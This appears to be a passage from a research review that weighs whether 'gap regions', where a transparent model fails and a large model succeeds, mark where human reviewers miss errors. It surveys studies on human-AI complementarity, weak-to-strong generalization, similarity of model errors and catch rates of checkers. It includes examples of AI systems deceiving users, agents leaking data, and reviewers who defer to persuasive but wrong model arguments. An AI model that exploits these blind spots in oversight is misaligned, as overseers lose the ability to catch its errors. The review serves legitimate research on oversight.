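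The task was easier than most oversight, though, because the experts had already scored every video and so had in effect solved each case before they checked the model's answer. Dong and colleagues also excluded planted errors that no one could verify from the video alone, and those on which the experts had no clear consensus. Excluding them was a sensible way to make the test fair, but it removed the cases that the proposal is about.

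A team testing a gap region could plant similar errors inside and outside it. This would show whether the cases themselves make errors harder to spot. The test would not detect any difference between planted errors and the ones a large model really makes.

### Where people and models go wrong

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, looked for "complementarity", which exists when people and a model make different mistakes and could correct each other. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Each item got nine judgements, three from people working alone and three with each of two kinds of help.

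Many of the items resembled oversight work. Participants judged whether an AI assistant was being deceptive, whether an agent's actions looked suspicious and whether a household robot should refuse a task. Other items were factual questions or puzzles. Shi and colleagues chose datasets on which a test model scored below 70 per cent, so that there would be plenty of mistakes to correct.

This table compares Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers with the most common answer among the three people who worked alone. The two middle shares are reported, and the others follow from them and the overall accuracies.

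| People | Sonnet | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 49.8% |
| right | wrong | 12.7% |
| wrong | right | 15.5% |
| wrong | wrong | 22.0% |

People were right on 62.5 per cent of items and Sonnet on 65.3 per cent. Someone who always knew whether to trust the person's answer or Sonnet's would have been right on 78.0 per cent.

These people did not see Sonnet's answers, but we can work out what would happen if they rejected every answer that differed from their own. On yes-or-no questions, their catch rate would equal the share of Sonnet's mistakes on which they were right. Across all items, this share was 37 per cent. Their false alarm rate would be 24 per cent, so they could tell right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. For questions with more than two possible answers, 37 per cent is a low estimate of the catch rate, because people would also reject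 a wrong answer when they had chosen a different wrong one.

Some of the differences between people and Sonnet followed a clear pattern:

- People correctly refused 48 unsafe household tasks that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet refused only 2 that people accepted. These were short tasks with the objects and actions spelled out.
- On safe tasks of the same type, Sonnet was right in 15 of the 16 disagreements, because people refused too much.
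- In reports by a trading agent that had received insider tips, Sonnet saw deception in 31 honest reports that people judged correctly. The reverse happened twice. But Sonnet also caught 4 deceptive reports that people missed.
- In a test of cultural knowledge, people won 96 of 119 disagreements when Sonnet had marked several options as true. Sonnet won 133 of 153 when it had marked only one.

The last pattern arose because more than nine in ten of these questions had exactly one true option, so an answer with several ticks was usually wrong. Anyone could use that rule to pick answers for review, and finding it took no second model. People are also good at correcting the model on the answers this rule picks out, whereas a gap region is supposed to show where they are bad at it.

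People's mistakes overlapped less with a model's than two models' mistakes did with each other. The correlation between right answers was 0.41 for people and a model, and 0.60 for Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. On seven of the eight datasets, people corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did, although Gemini was more accurate overall. A team that used a second model as a substitute for human reviewers would have underestimated how much people could contribute.

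### Help that leads to fewer corrections

In the first kind of help, people saw Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, with a short argument for each. In the second, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The last column is derived from the reported changes.

| | Accuracy on all items | When the model was wrong | When the model was right |
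|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 76% |
| With Sonnet's three answers | 61.7% | 20.6% | 84% |
| Alone, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 78% |
| With Gemini's smaller questions | 64.5% | 21.8% | 89% |

With Gemini's help, people were right more often overall but corrected far fewer of its mistakes. Gemini was right on about 63 per cent of items. People's accuracy rose by 11.5 points on those items, which added 7.3 points to overall accuracy, and fell by 14.4 points on the rest, which took away 5.3. With Sonnet's help, the gain added less than the loss took away, so overall accuracy fell slightly.

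A supervisor who measured only overall accuracy would have concluded that Gemini's help improved oversight. This effect gets stronger as models improve, because agreeing with the model more often then leads to the correct judgment on more of the items.

Shi and colleagues collected the three sets of judgements in separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random, so some of the difference between them may come from who took part. But the fall in corrections was large and appeared with both kinds of help.

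The details suggest that people were mostly following the model. In the deception test, the model's preferred answer was sometimes wrong when one of its listed alternatives was right. Of the people who picked a listed answer in these cases, only 11 per cent chose the right one, even though the list did not show which answer the model preferred. In the test of cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96 per cent of the smaller questions, so people had little to do except read them.

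In one conversation, an assistant chose an answer about eating disorders that made sense only if the user was male. When the user asked about their own gender, the assistant said it had no information about that. All three people who worked alone recognised this reply as deceptive. Sonnet's list included an argument that the reply was truthful, and two of the three people who saw the list accepted that argument.

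The effect also varied widely between tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points in a test about when to treat groups of people differently, but Sonnet's list lowered it by 26 points in a test of factual search. The assistant could not search the web in that test, though the version of Sonnet in the comparison could.

Some apparent mistakes by people were actually labeling errors. Shi and colleagues read an agent transcript on which people seemed to have wrongly followed the model's verdict of "suspicious", and found that the agent had leaked data, so the verdict was right. A catch rate based on such a label would count a justified rejection as a false alarm.

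### Deciding which cases people should handle

If people can correct only some of a model's mistakes, it matters which cases they check. One common approach is to send them the cases where the model is least confident. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), using GPT-5-mini and a mixture of knowledge questions, long documents and deception tests.

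On the low-confidence cases, people working alone were right 28.4 per cent of the time and the model was right 37.7 per cent of the time. When people saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations, their accuracy rose to 38.3 per cent. Almost all of that gain came from accepting good suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's suggestions were right and by 5.3 points where they were wrong, and the smaller rise could easily be due to chance.

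People had done much better on the full set of questions, where their majority answer was right about half the time. The two sets had different mixes of questions, but many of the cases the model was unsure about seem to have been hard for people too. Sending these cases to reviewers makes sense if the model makes most of its mistakes on them, but reviewers may be least able to help with them.

Across all the cases, choosing between the model's answer and people's answer according to confidence gave 69.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 68.9 per cent for the model alone. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9 per cent of items, which limits how much any method of choosing could improve on the model.

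Shi and colleagues had more room to improve but did little better. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and source of human answers. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average score was 0.3 points below that of the human or the model alone, whichever was better. With Gemini, one fitted rule always chose the model's answer.

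The rules failed most often in the safety tests. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases that people had judged correctly, so no rule based on its uncertainty would send those cases to a person. Gap regions might help because they do not depend on how confident the large model is.

The researchers also tried describing in plain language the kinds of case that people handle better, which is closer to the proposal. They used patterns from the earlier study by Xu and colleagues, such as facts that anyone can look up and attempts at emotional manipulation. A language model then decided whether each new question fitted one of these descriptions. Overall, this method did about one point worse than using the model for everything. It improved results in the deception test but worsened them in the test of cultural knowledge. Because the patterns came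 from different tasks, the result is better evidence that descriptions can transfer badly than that they fail in general.

In a smaller experiment, Shi and colleagues trained part of a language model to predict directly whether a person would answer a question correctly. Its AUC was 0.61, only a little better than guessing, and 0.52 for knowledge questions. The predictor had few examples to learn from, so a larger effort might do better. Still, a gap score would have to beat this kind of result without the advantage of learning from people's answers, since it only compares two models.

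### Showing reviewers the transparent model

Reviewers can follow how a transparent model reached its answer, so showing them that answer might help. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested a related idea in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. They all saw the same apartments and almost exactly the same predictions, but only some saw the model's weights, and the model appeared to use two features for some participants and eight for others.

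People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions most accurately, with an average error of $132,000, compared with $206,000 to $261,000 in the other groups. But they did not follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate.

The model predicted much too high a price for a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. Surprisingly, people who could see that weight stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices typical of the United States, gave the same result.

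Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights gave people too much to take in, so they overlooked how odd the apartment was. Two later experiments fit that explanation, since the difference disappeared when people made their own estimate before seeing the model, or when a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual. A supervisor could give reviewers a similar warning by telling them that a case is in a gap region. This might not work as well, because three bathrooms in a small apartment look odd as soon as someone mentions them, and a gap region may contain nothing so obvious.

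In these experiments, people checked the transparent model itself. A reviewer in the proposal would be checking a large model, with the transparent model as a second opinion, and inside a gap region that opinion is often wrong. In the gap region of 200 cases from the first example, the two models disagree on 90, and the large model is right on 80 of those. Suppose reviewers reject the large model's answer whenever the transparent model disagrees:

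| | Mistakes caught | Catch rate | Right answers rejected | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the gap region | 10 of 30 | 33% | 80 of 170 | 47% |
| Outside it | 20 of 70 | 29% | 50 of 730 | 7% |

Inside the region, this is worse than rejecting answers at random. In the other 20 mistakes there, both models give the same wrong answer, so a reviewer who looked at the transparent model would feel reassured.

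Real reviewers would not follow the transparent model so mechanically, but judging by the numbers, it seems better to use the model to choose cases and hide its answers from reviewers. If a supervisor does show the answers, it is probably safer to ask reviewers for their own judgement first. Shi and colleagues recommend testing this order for advice from large models. They also suggest showing people evidence without the model's verdict, which led to better decisions in an earlier study of fact-checking.

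### Teaching people where a model fails

Another way to use a region is to teach it to reviewers in advance. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) built a system that uses records of people doing a task alone and with a model's help to find groups of similar cases where people trust the model too much or too little. A language model then writes a description of each group. One description, for people looking for traffic lights in blurred photographs, includes the instruction to ignore the model on highways at night. People then practise on examples from each group and get feedback.

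They compared several versions of the training on the traffic-light photographs and on multiple-choice exam questions.

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Model alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person with model, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with model, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| After lessons, with advice on each case | 79.9% | 73.7% |
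| Advice on each case, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons improved results on the traffic light task by 5.4 points. They made no real difference on the exam questions, where advice about when to trust the model may have made results worse. Mozannar and colleagues note that the model was 20 points better than people on the exam questions and gave convincing explanations. Someone who learns to distrust the model on a question still has to find the right answer, and many participants presumably couldn't. The traffic light task has only two possible answers, so someone who rejects the model's answer is left with the other one.

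Some of the lessons may also have been poor. One description for the exam questions covered algebra, biology, public relations and statistics, which is too broad to give people much help in deciding when to be careful.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the exam lessons had failed. To check whether there was anything to teach, they first sorted questions by existing labels, such as school subject, and looked for groups where the model was wrong at least one time in three. GPT-3.5, the model in the exam experiment, was wrong that often in every mathematics subject. In a separate set of school mathematics problems, five such groups covered 38 per cent of its mistakes. The stronger GPT-4o had only one such group, which covered 11 per cent of its mistakes.

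So there were patterns to teach, but automatic methods did not find them reliably. One method that asked a language model to describe the mistakes came fairly close, while the method from the exam experiment did not. A search for gap regions could be unreliable in the same way, even if the regions exist. If better models have fewer large groups of mistakes, there may also be less to teach.

The third problem was how to measure success. Stringham and colleagues measured how well people predicted whether the model would get a question right, rather than scoring the final answer. By this measure, teaching helped on a task where it had shown no benefit to the combined accuracy of people and the model. Predicting whether the model is right is closer to what an overseer does, because noticing a likely mistake is useful even to someone who can't correct it.

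However, people can learn which questions a model may fail on without getting better at checking its answers. In a group where one answer in three is wrong, a person who has learned the pattern and rejects everything will catch every mistake but also reject every right answer. Reporting the catch rate and the false alarm rate separately would show whether this had happened.

These lessons also cover a different kind of region from the one in the proposal. Stringham and colleagues looked for regions where the model often fails, and Mozannar and colleagues looked for regions where people misjudge when to rely on it.

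### Inside and outside a gap region

None of these experiments tested whether people miss more mistakes in a gap region, where a transparent model trained on the same tasks fails. Zhou and colleagues sorted cases by how hard people expected them to be, and Shi and colleagues sorted them by dataset and by whether the model was right.

The same question matters for code. In the study described at the start, 36 people overseeing a coding agent missed silent defects and felt confident. Shi and colleagues also mention a 2024 study of CriticGPT, a model that criticises answers to help people find bugs. CriticGPT improved individual reviewers' work, but people and the model together did no better than the model alone. Such studies test whether help works on average, while the proposal is about which pieces of code need it most.

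A direct test does not need to be very large. If reviewers caught 70 per cent of mistakes outside a gap region and 40 per cent inside, as in the first example, 50 wrong answers in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a difference between 70 and 60 per cent would take about 350 in each group. These figures assume that each answer is judged separately. The test would also need correct answers to measure false alarms.

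A rough version may be possible without recruiting anyone, because Zhou and colleagues have published the questions, the models' answers and the participants' verdicts on them. A team could, for example, train a transparent model on the science questions and look for groups of questions where it does poorly and GPT-4 does well. If the survey included enough wrong answers from GPT-4 in those groups, the team could check whether participants accepted them more often than wrong answers elsewhere.

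## Experiments in which weaker models stand in for human checkers

Experiments with human reviewers are slow and expensive, so researchers often replace the reviewers with a weak language model. It can label or judge thousands of answers, and researchers can choose how much weaker it is than the model it supervises. This also lets them imitate people supervising a future model more capable than any person. They can't study that situation directly, because nobody could say for certain which of the model's answers were right. When a small model supervises a large one, people still know the right answers and can measure how well the supervision worked.

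### Learning from a weak teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the best-known version of this experiment, using OpenAI models up to GPT-4. It has three steps:

1. Train a weak model on correct answers to a task, then have it answer new questions. Some of its answers will be wrong.
2. Train a strong model on the weak model's answers.
3. Train another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

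The strong model might simply learn to repeat the weak model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues measured how far it did better than that:

share of the gap recovered = (student's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct answers − weak model's accuracy)

If the weak model is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 75 per cent and the copy trained on correct answers 90 per cent, the student has recovered half the gap. When a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered half the gap. Adding a training term that favours confident predictions raised the share recovered to nearly 80 per cent. Results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, and no method worked well on every task.

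Burns and colleagues suggest that the strong model already has much of the ability the task requires, so the weak labels only have to elicit it. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), adds that the strong model was right even on some hard problems where the weak model had failed. Those problems resemble gap cases, with the weak model in place of the transparent one. If human labels worked the same way, labeling errors in a gap region might harm training less than expected.

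But the weak model in this experiment is a teacher, not a checker. It labels the questions before the strong model is trained and never accepts or rejects the strong model's answers. The experiment therefore doesn't test assumption 3, that hard-to-solve cases are also hard to check.

The student also learns some of the weak model's wrong labels. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) warns that discarding those labels can leave the student worse at hard questions. A weak model tends to make its mistakes on hard questions, so filtering out those mistakes also removes much of the gap region from the training data. The paper's method improves both the labels and the selection of questions. On two sets of mathematics problems, it recovered up to 100 per cent of the gap for some models.

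### Why disagreement can measure the improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that a student can be guaranteed to beat its teacher, and by how much. Their theorem is about predicting numbers and uses squared error. Let f be the true value for an input, w the weak model's prediction and s the student's prediction after training on w. Then, under conditions explained below,

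average of (s − f)² ≤ average of (w − f)² − average of (s − w)²

The last term is the disagreement between student and teacher. If the weak teacher's error is 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.07, the student's error is at most 0.20 − 0.07 = 0.13. Measuring the disagreement doesn't require knowing f.

Let V be the set of all prediction rules that training could give the student. The theorem has three conditions:

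- V contains the true rule f.
- V is convex, which means that if it contains two rules, it also contains every weighted average of them. This is true when training adjusts only a final linear layer.
- Training finds the rule in V that is closest to w, measured over all inputs.

The proof starts by splitting the weak model's error at s:

w − f = (w − s) + (s − f)

average of (w − f)² = average of (w − s)² + average of (s − f)² + 2c

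where c is the average of (w − s)(s − f). The theorem follows if c is not negative.

To show this, start at s and move a small fraction t of the way towards f. Both s and f are in V, so by convexity the new rule is in V too. Its squared distance from w is

average of (w − s)² + 2tc + t² × average of (s − f)²

This can't be smaller than the average of (w − s)², because s is the closest rule to w. If c were negative, a small enough t would make it smaller than that, since t² shrinks faster than t. So c is zero or positive. Geometrically, s is the projection of w onto V. The triangle with corners w, s and f has an angle of at least 90 degrees at s, and the result is a version of Pythagoras' theorem.

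Training brings the student as close to the weak model w as V allows. Under these conditions, anything the student fails to copy from w is a mistake, but the student still copies every mistake that V can express. If V contains w, the student becomes identical to w and gains nothing.

This matters for the gap proposal because a transparent model's mistakes are simple. A large model could probably learn to reproduce a four-line rule list exactly, including its errors. A weak neural network makes messier mistakes, some of which a strong model may be unable to copy, so the encouraging results with weak networks may not hold when the teacher is a transparent model. People presumably make both kinds of mistake.

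### When the conditions hold only roughly

Charikar and colleagues also prove a looser version for a student that can only get close to f and sees a limited number of examples. This version adds error terms to the right-hand side, including one proportional to the square root of the distance between f and the best rule in V. If that distance is 0.01, its square root is 0.1, so the extra term could easily cancel a gain of 0.07.

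In experiments on artificial data, the strong student's error was lower than its weak teacher's by almost exactly the amount the two disagreed. On real data about how readily molecules dissolve in fat, the same strong model was trained with eight different weak teachers. In all eight cases, the student's error was 0.04 to 0.17 higher than the teacher's error minus the disagreement. This calculation was still useful for choosing a teacher, since the teacher with the lowest predicted student error produced the best student.

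Using the formula also requires knowing which model is better. When Charikar and colleagues had the better model teach the worse one, the disagreement matched how much worse the student did than its teacher. The same happened when they gave both models little data for learning the general features of the task. The bigger network then learned worse features than the smaller one, so it was no longer the better model.

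Several later papers relax the conditions. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to classification with cross-entropy loss, which penalizes a model for giving the right answer low probability. They also replace the convexity condition by training a weighted mixture of strong models, though this adds an error term that shrinks as the mixture grows. Their version needs an unusual training objective that measures the difference between student and teacher in the opposite direction from the standard one. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives upper and lower bounds for classification, which show that the weak model's accuracy, and how well its confidence matches that accuracy, limit what the student can achieve.

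Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, drop the first two conditions and give a formula for the leftover error. For squared error, it is proportional to the student's typical error multiplied by the distance between the student's predictions and the average prediction of all the weak teachers that could have led to that student. The leftover error disappears if the student's predictions match that average. In one simple kind of regression, making the student large enough guarantees a match. However, a team normally can't compute the average, so it would have trouble confirming the match.

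### An average over all inputs

All of these results are about average error, and Xu and colleagues also average over repeated training runs. The student can still be worse than its teacher on some kinds of input. The invented figures below, for two equal-sized groups, are consistent with the theorem and a disagreement of 0.07.

| | Weak model's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.30 | 0.08 |
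| Group B | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.13 |

A supervisor who saw only the averages would trust the student over its teacher in both groups, even though training on the teacher's labels left the student worse in group B. Measuring the disagreement separately in each group would not fix this, because the proof holds only for the whole range of inputs on which the student was fitted. Even correct error figures for each group would not show where a checker would overlook the errors.

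### How alike two models' mistakes are

Two accurate models will often be right together by chance, so a measure of similarity has to allow for their accuracy. An existing measure, called error consistency, compares how often both models are right or both are wrong with how often this would happen if their mistakes were independent:

similarity = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

In the 1,000-case example, the transparent model and the large model are both right on 77 per cent of cases and both wrong on 7 per cent, so the observed figure is 0.84. With accuracies of 80 and 90 per cent, independent models would give 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The similarity is therefore (0.84 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.38. A similarity of 0 means the models are no more alike than independent ones, and 1 is the maximum.

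*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refines this measure for questions with several options. Two models that choose different wrong answers no longer count as alike. The refined measure also uses the probabilities the models give to each option. Observed agreement is the chance that answers drawn from the two models' probabilities would match. If one model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on a yes-or-no question and the other gives it 0.6, their observed agreement is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. Expected agreement is the agreement between two imaginary independent models that are as good on average as the real ones and spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options.

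In a repeat of the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks, students gained more when they started out less similar to their teachers. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but much of that came from the accuracy gap between teacher and student. Adjusting for the gap weakened the correlation to −0.35. So the teacher seems to contribute something by having different strengths from the student, though the adjusted correlation is modest and doesn't establish cause.

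In the same experiment, Goel and colleagues divided the test questions by whether the weak teacher was right and whether a strong model trained on correct answers was right. Where only the strong model was right, the student was right 71.9 per cent of the time. Where only the teacher was right, the student was right 42.2 per cent of the time. The student therefore kept or recovered most of the answers that the strong model knew and the teacher did not, and learned some that training on correct answers had missed. Much of the 71.9 per cent may reflect knowledge the student already had, since it was right on 75.1 per cent of all questions before the training.

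### Models that favour similar models

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge free-text answers without access to the correct ones, which is closer to what a reviewer does. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked as correct 71 per cent of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B but only 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama scored ten percentage points higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions. For all nine judges, the preference for similar models remained after adjusting for accuracy.

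This fits assumption 3, because a judge that would have given a certain wrong answer itself is likely to accept it from another model. It suggests that a checker's ability to catch a mistake depends on whether it would make the same one, and a difficult question doesn't always lead the checker and the model to the same wrong answer.

Shared mistakes may also become more common. Goel and colleagues studied 130 language models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when the comparison included only models from different developers. Harder questions explained little of the trend. If the trend continues, a second model will become less useful as a check on the first. The gap between two models will also reveal less, because both models will get more of the larger model's mistaken cases wrong.

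### Do harder problems hide more mistakes?

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested the link between solving and checking more directly. They had 15 models solve about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and check one another's solutions. To measure difficulty, they had every model attempt each problem 64 times and took the average share of correct attempts. They then gave the checkers a mixture of right and wrong solutions.

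The checkers rejected correct solutions more often when problems were harder, but how often they caught mistakes had no consistent relationship with difficulty. The proposal expects reviewers to miss more mistakes on hard cases, and these models did not reliably do so.

Zhou and colleagues found, in the checkers' written reasoning, a likely reason why checkers reject right solutions to hard problems. A checker often solves the problem itself and compares answers. On hard problems its own answer is more often wrong, which leads it to reject a right solution. Checkers had made this mistake in 39.1 per cent of the cases where they rejected a right solution to a hard problem. The same habit may help keep the catch rate up, because when the checker and the solver are both wrong, their answers will often differ and the checker will correctly reject the solution, though for a bad reason. This could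 not happen on a yes-or-no question, where two wrong answers are always the same.

This is evidence against assumption 3 for models, at least if "hard to check" means that mistakes slip through. But the checkers did become worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones, because they caught mistakes at a steady rate while raising more false alarms. A supervisor would see a growing number of needless objections. Replacing a small checker with GPT-4o also helped little on the hardest problems.

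The strength of the model that wrote the solution had a much clearer effect on the catch rate. The checker Qwen2.5-72B caught 68 per cent of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 per cent of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tend to contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. A stronger model may miss a case early and then reason consistently from there, producing a well-organised solution with a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues compared the solvers only on problems that each had got wrong at least once, so the difference was not simply due to stronger models failing on harder problems.

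That finding also held for models trained to reason at length before answering. The result for difficulty held only in part, because the false alarm rate still rose with difficulty but the catch rate behaved differently in these models, which now matter most. The study also measured difficulty for models in general, so a problem that every model usually fails counts as hard even though it shows no gap between weak and strong models. A closer test could use the same data to compare catch rates on problems that the smallest models fail and the largest solve with catch rates on the other problems.

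Other experiments examine the gap in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often oversight would succeed through a chain of progressively stronger models. When the final model is 400 points above the first overseer on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, the estimated success rate is between 9 and 52 per cent, depending on the task. The rate is lower when the final model is stronger still.

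### Using disagreement to flag mistakes

A supervisor has to choose cases for review before anyone has recorded the right answers. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use a second model to flag likely mistakes without those answers. The second model computes the probability of the words in the first model's answer, without generating any text itself. If the probability is low, the answer is suspect.

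The score, called cross-model perplexity, is 2 raised to the power of the average surprise in bits. Suppose an answer has two tokens, and the second model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The surprises are 1 and 3 bits, the average is 2, and the score is 4. If the second model had given both tokens a probability of 1, the score would be 1.

On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, the score picked out wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.73. The first model's own uncertainty reached only 0.59, because it is low when the model is confidently wrong.

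To test whether the signal works best when the second model is much more capable, Gorbett and Jana correlated the AUC for each pair of models with the difference in the two models' accuracy.

| Task | Correlation with the accuracy gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| TriviaQA (short factual answers) | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −0.22 | 0.43 |

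Only the TriviaQA result is statistically significant, and with at most 15 or so pairs per task, a moderate effect in either direction could have gone undetected on the other two. Gorbett and Jana think that to catch a wrong fact, a second model needs knowledge that the first lacks. On multiple-choice questions, it may be enough that the two models were trained differently. One of the best pairs on MMLU was two models of the same size from different developers.

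A team that ranked its tasks by the size of the gap between two models would therefore not learn how well one model's surprise predicts the other's errors. A more basic problem is that the second model in every pair was at least as accurate as the first, whereas the proposal uses a transparent model that is less accurate than the large model it checks. For one pair on TriviaQA, with accuracies only one point apart, the AUC was 0.42, which is worse than guessing. A weaker checker might do worse still, since its surprise would often mean only that it could not answer the question.

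### Proving that two models share mistakes

Disagreement between two models cannot flag a mistake that both make. When recorded answers are available, the earlier formula for yes-or-no tasks gives the share of cases that both models get wrong. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) examine what a team can establish without those answers.

They begin with two models that judge whether claims are true. Suppose the models wrongly accept a share p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The share of false claims that both accept is

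p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If the first model accepts 10 per cent of false claims and the second accepts 5 per cent, the share that both accept is 0.5 per cent when their errors are independent. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises it to about 2.5 per cent. The maximum is 5 per cent, when the first model makes every mistake the second makes.

Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with an opposite so that they can find shared errors without recorded answers. For example, they might pair "61 is less than 72" with "61 is more than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and anyone can see this without doing the arithmetic. If two models each accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake.

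Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim, and in the other 4, both reject it. The team can prove that the models share an error on at least 6 per cent of the pairs. In the other 4, the models' answers are consistent, so without the correct answers the team can't tell these pairs from ones that both models got right.

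Gorbett and colleagues tried this on 15 models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. Some models answered "yes" to almost everything, which produces many easy contradictions, so the researchers adjusted for that. The method then certified 30 to 78 per cent of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. On three of the datasets, 8 to 37 per cent of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, and the method could prove that 2 to 11 per cent of the claims were false.

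They also prove that no similar method could rule out further shared errors without extra assumptions, so agreement between two models on unlabelled cases can't show that a region is safe to leave unreviewed. Choosing models from different developers lowered the correlation between their errors but changed the rate of shared errors by less than one percentage point. This is because about half of that rate comes from the p₁p₂ term and would exist even if the errors were independent.

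The method would usually certify no missed errors for the two models in the gap proposal, because a transparent model that gives one prediction per case, such as "arrest" or "no arrest", never accepts both of two opposite claims. The method might be more useful for studying reviewers. A team could show a reviewer opposite claims from the large model some time apart and count how often the reviewer accepted both. That count would be a minimum number of missed errors inside and outside a gap region, even for questions that nobody can answer for certain.

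### A weak language model, a transparent model and a person

A weak language model is a poor substitute for a transparent model. GPT-2 had more than 100 million parameters, and the smallest models in the recent studies have more. Nobody can state the rule such a model follows, so its failures don't show the limits of any explanation a person could hold in mind. Its mistakes are also partly accidents of training, while a rule list makes the same mistake on every case that fits the rule. That difference alone could change how much a strong model learns from each kind of model, according to the argument from the projection theorem.

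Model checkers resemble people more closely in some respects. They missed far more of the mistakes made by stronger models, and people seem to have had similar trouble when later language models began to give plausible wrong answers instead of obvious nonsense. But the model checkers were more likely to reject solutions to hard problems, while the people who checked answers from GPT-4 and earlier models did not reject more of them on hard questions. The tasks were different, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model checker could raise more false alarms and miss fewer mistakes than a person would.

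Their mistakes also tend to fall on different cases, as the exam studies and the work by Shi and colleagues showed. Burns and colleagues warn that weak models may make different kinds of error from human supervisors. They add that a strong model trained on human writing may imitate human errors especially easily, which would make people worse teachers than the experiments suggest. The strong models' original training data also included human-level answers, which may have made it unusually easy for them to outperform a weak teacher.

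The weak teacher has another advantage over most reviewers, because researchers first train it on many correct answers to the task, while a reviewer facing an unfamiliar kind of case has had no such preparation. In the experiments by Goel and colleagues, this training made the small teachers about four points more accurate than the larger students were at the start.

Researchers could measure these differences by having a short rule list, a weak language model and a group of people all judge the same set of answers from a strong model. Burns and colleagues mention schoolchildren as another possible source of weak supervision. If the human judges missed the same wrong answers as the weak model, experiments with weak models would be a reasonable guide to human oversight. If the human judges' errors were concentrated on answers that the rule list also misjudged, that would directly support the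 gap proposal.
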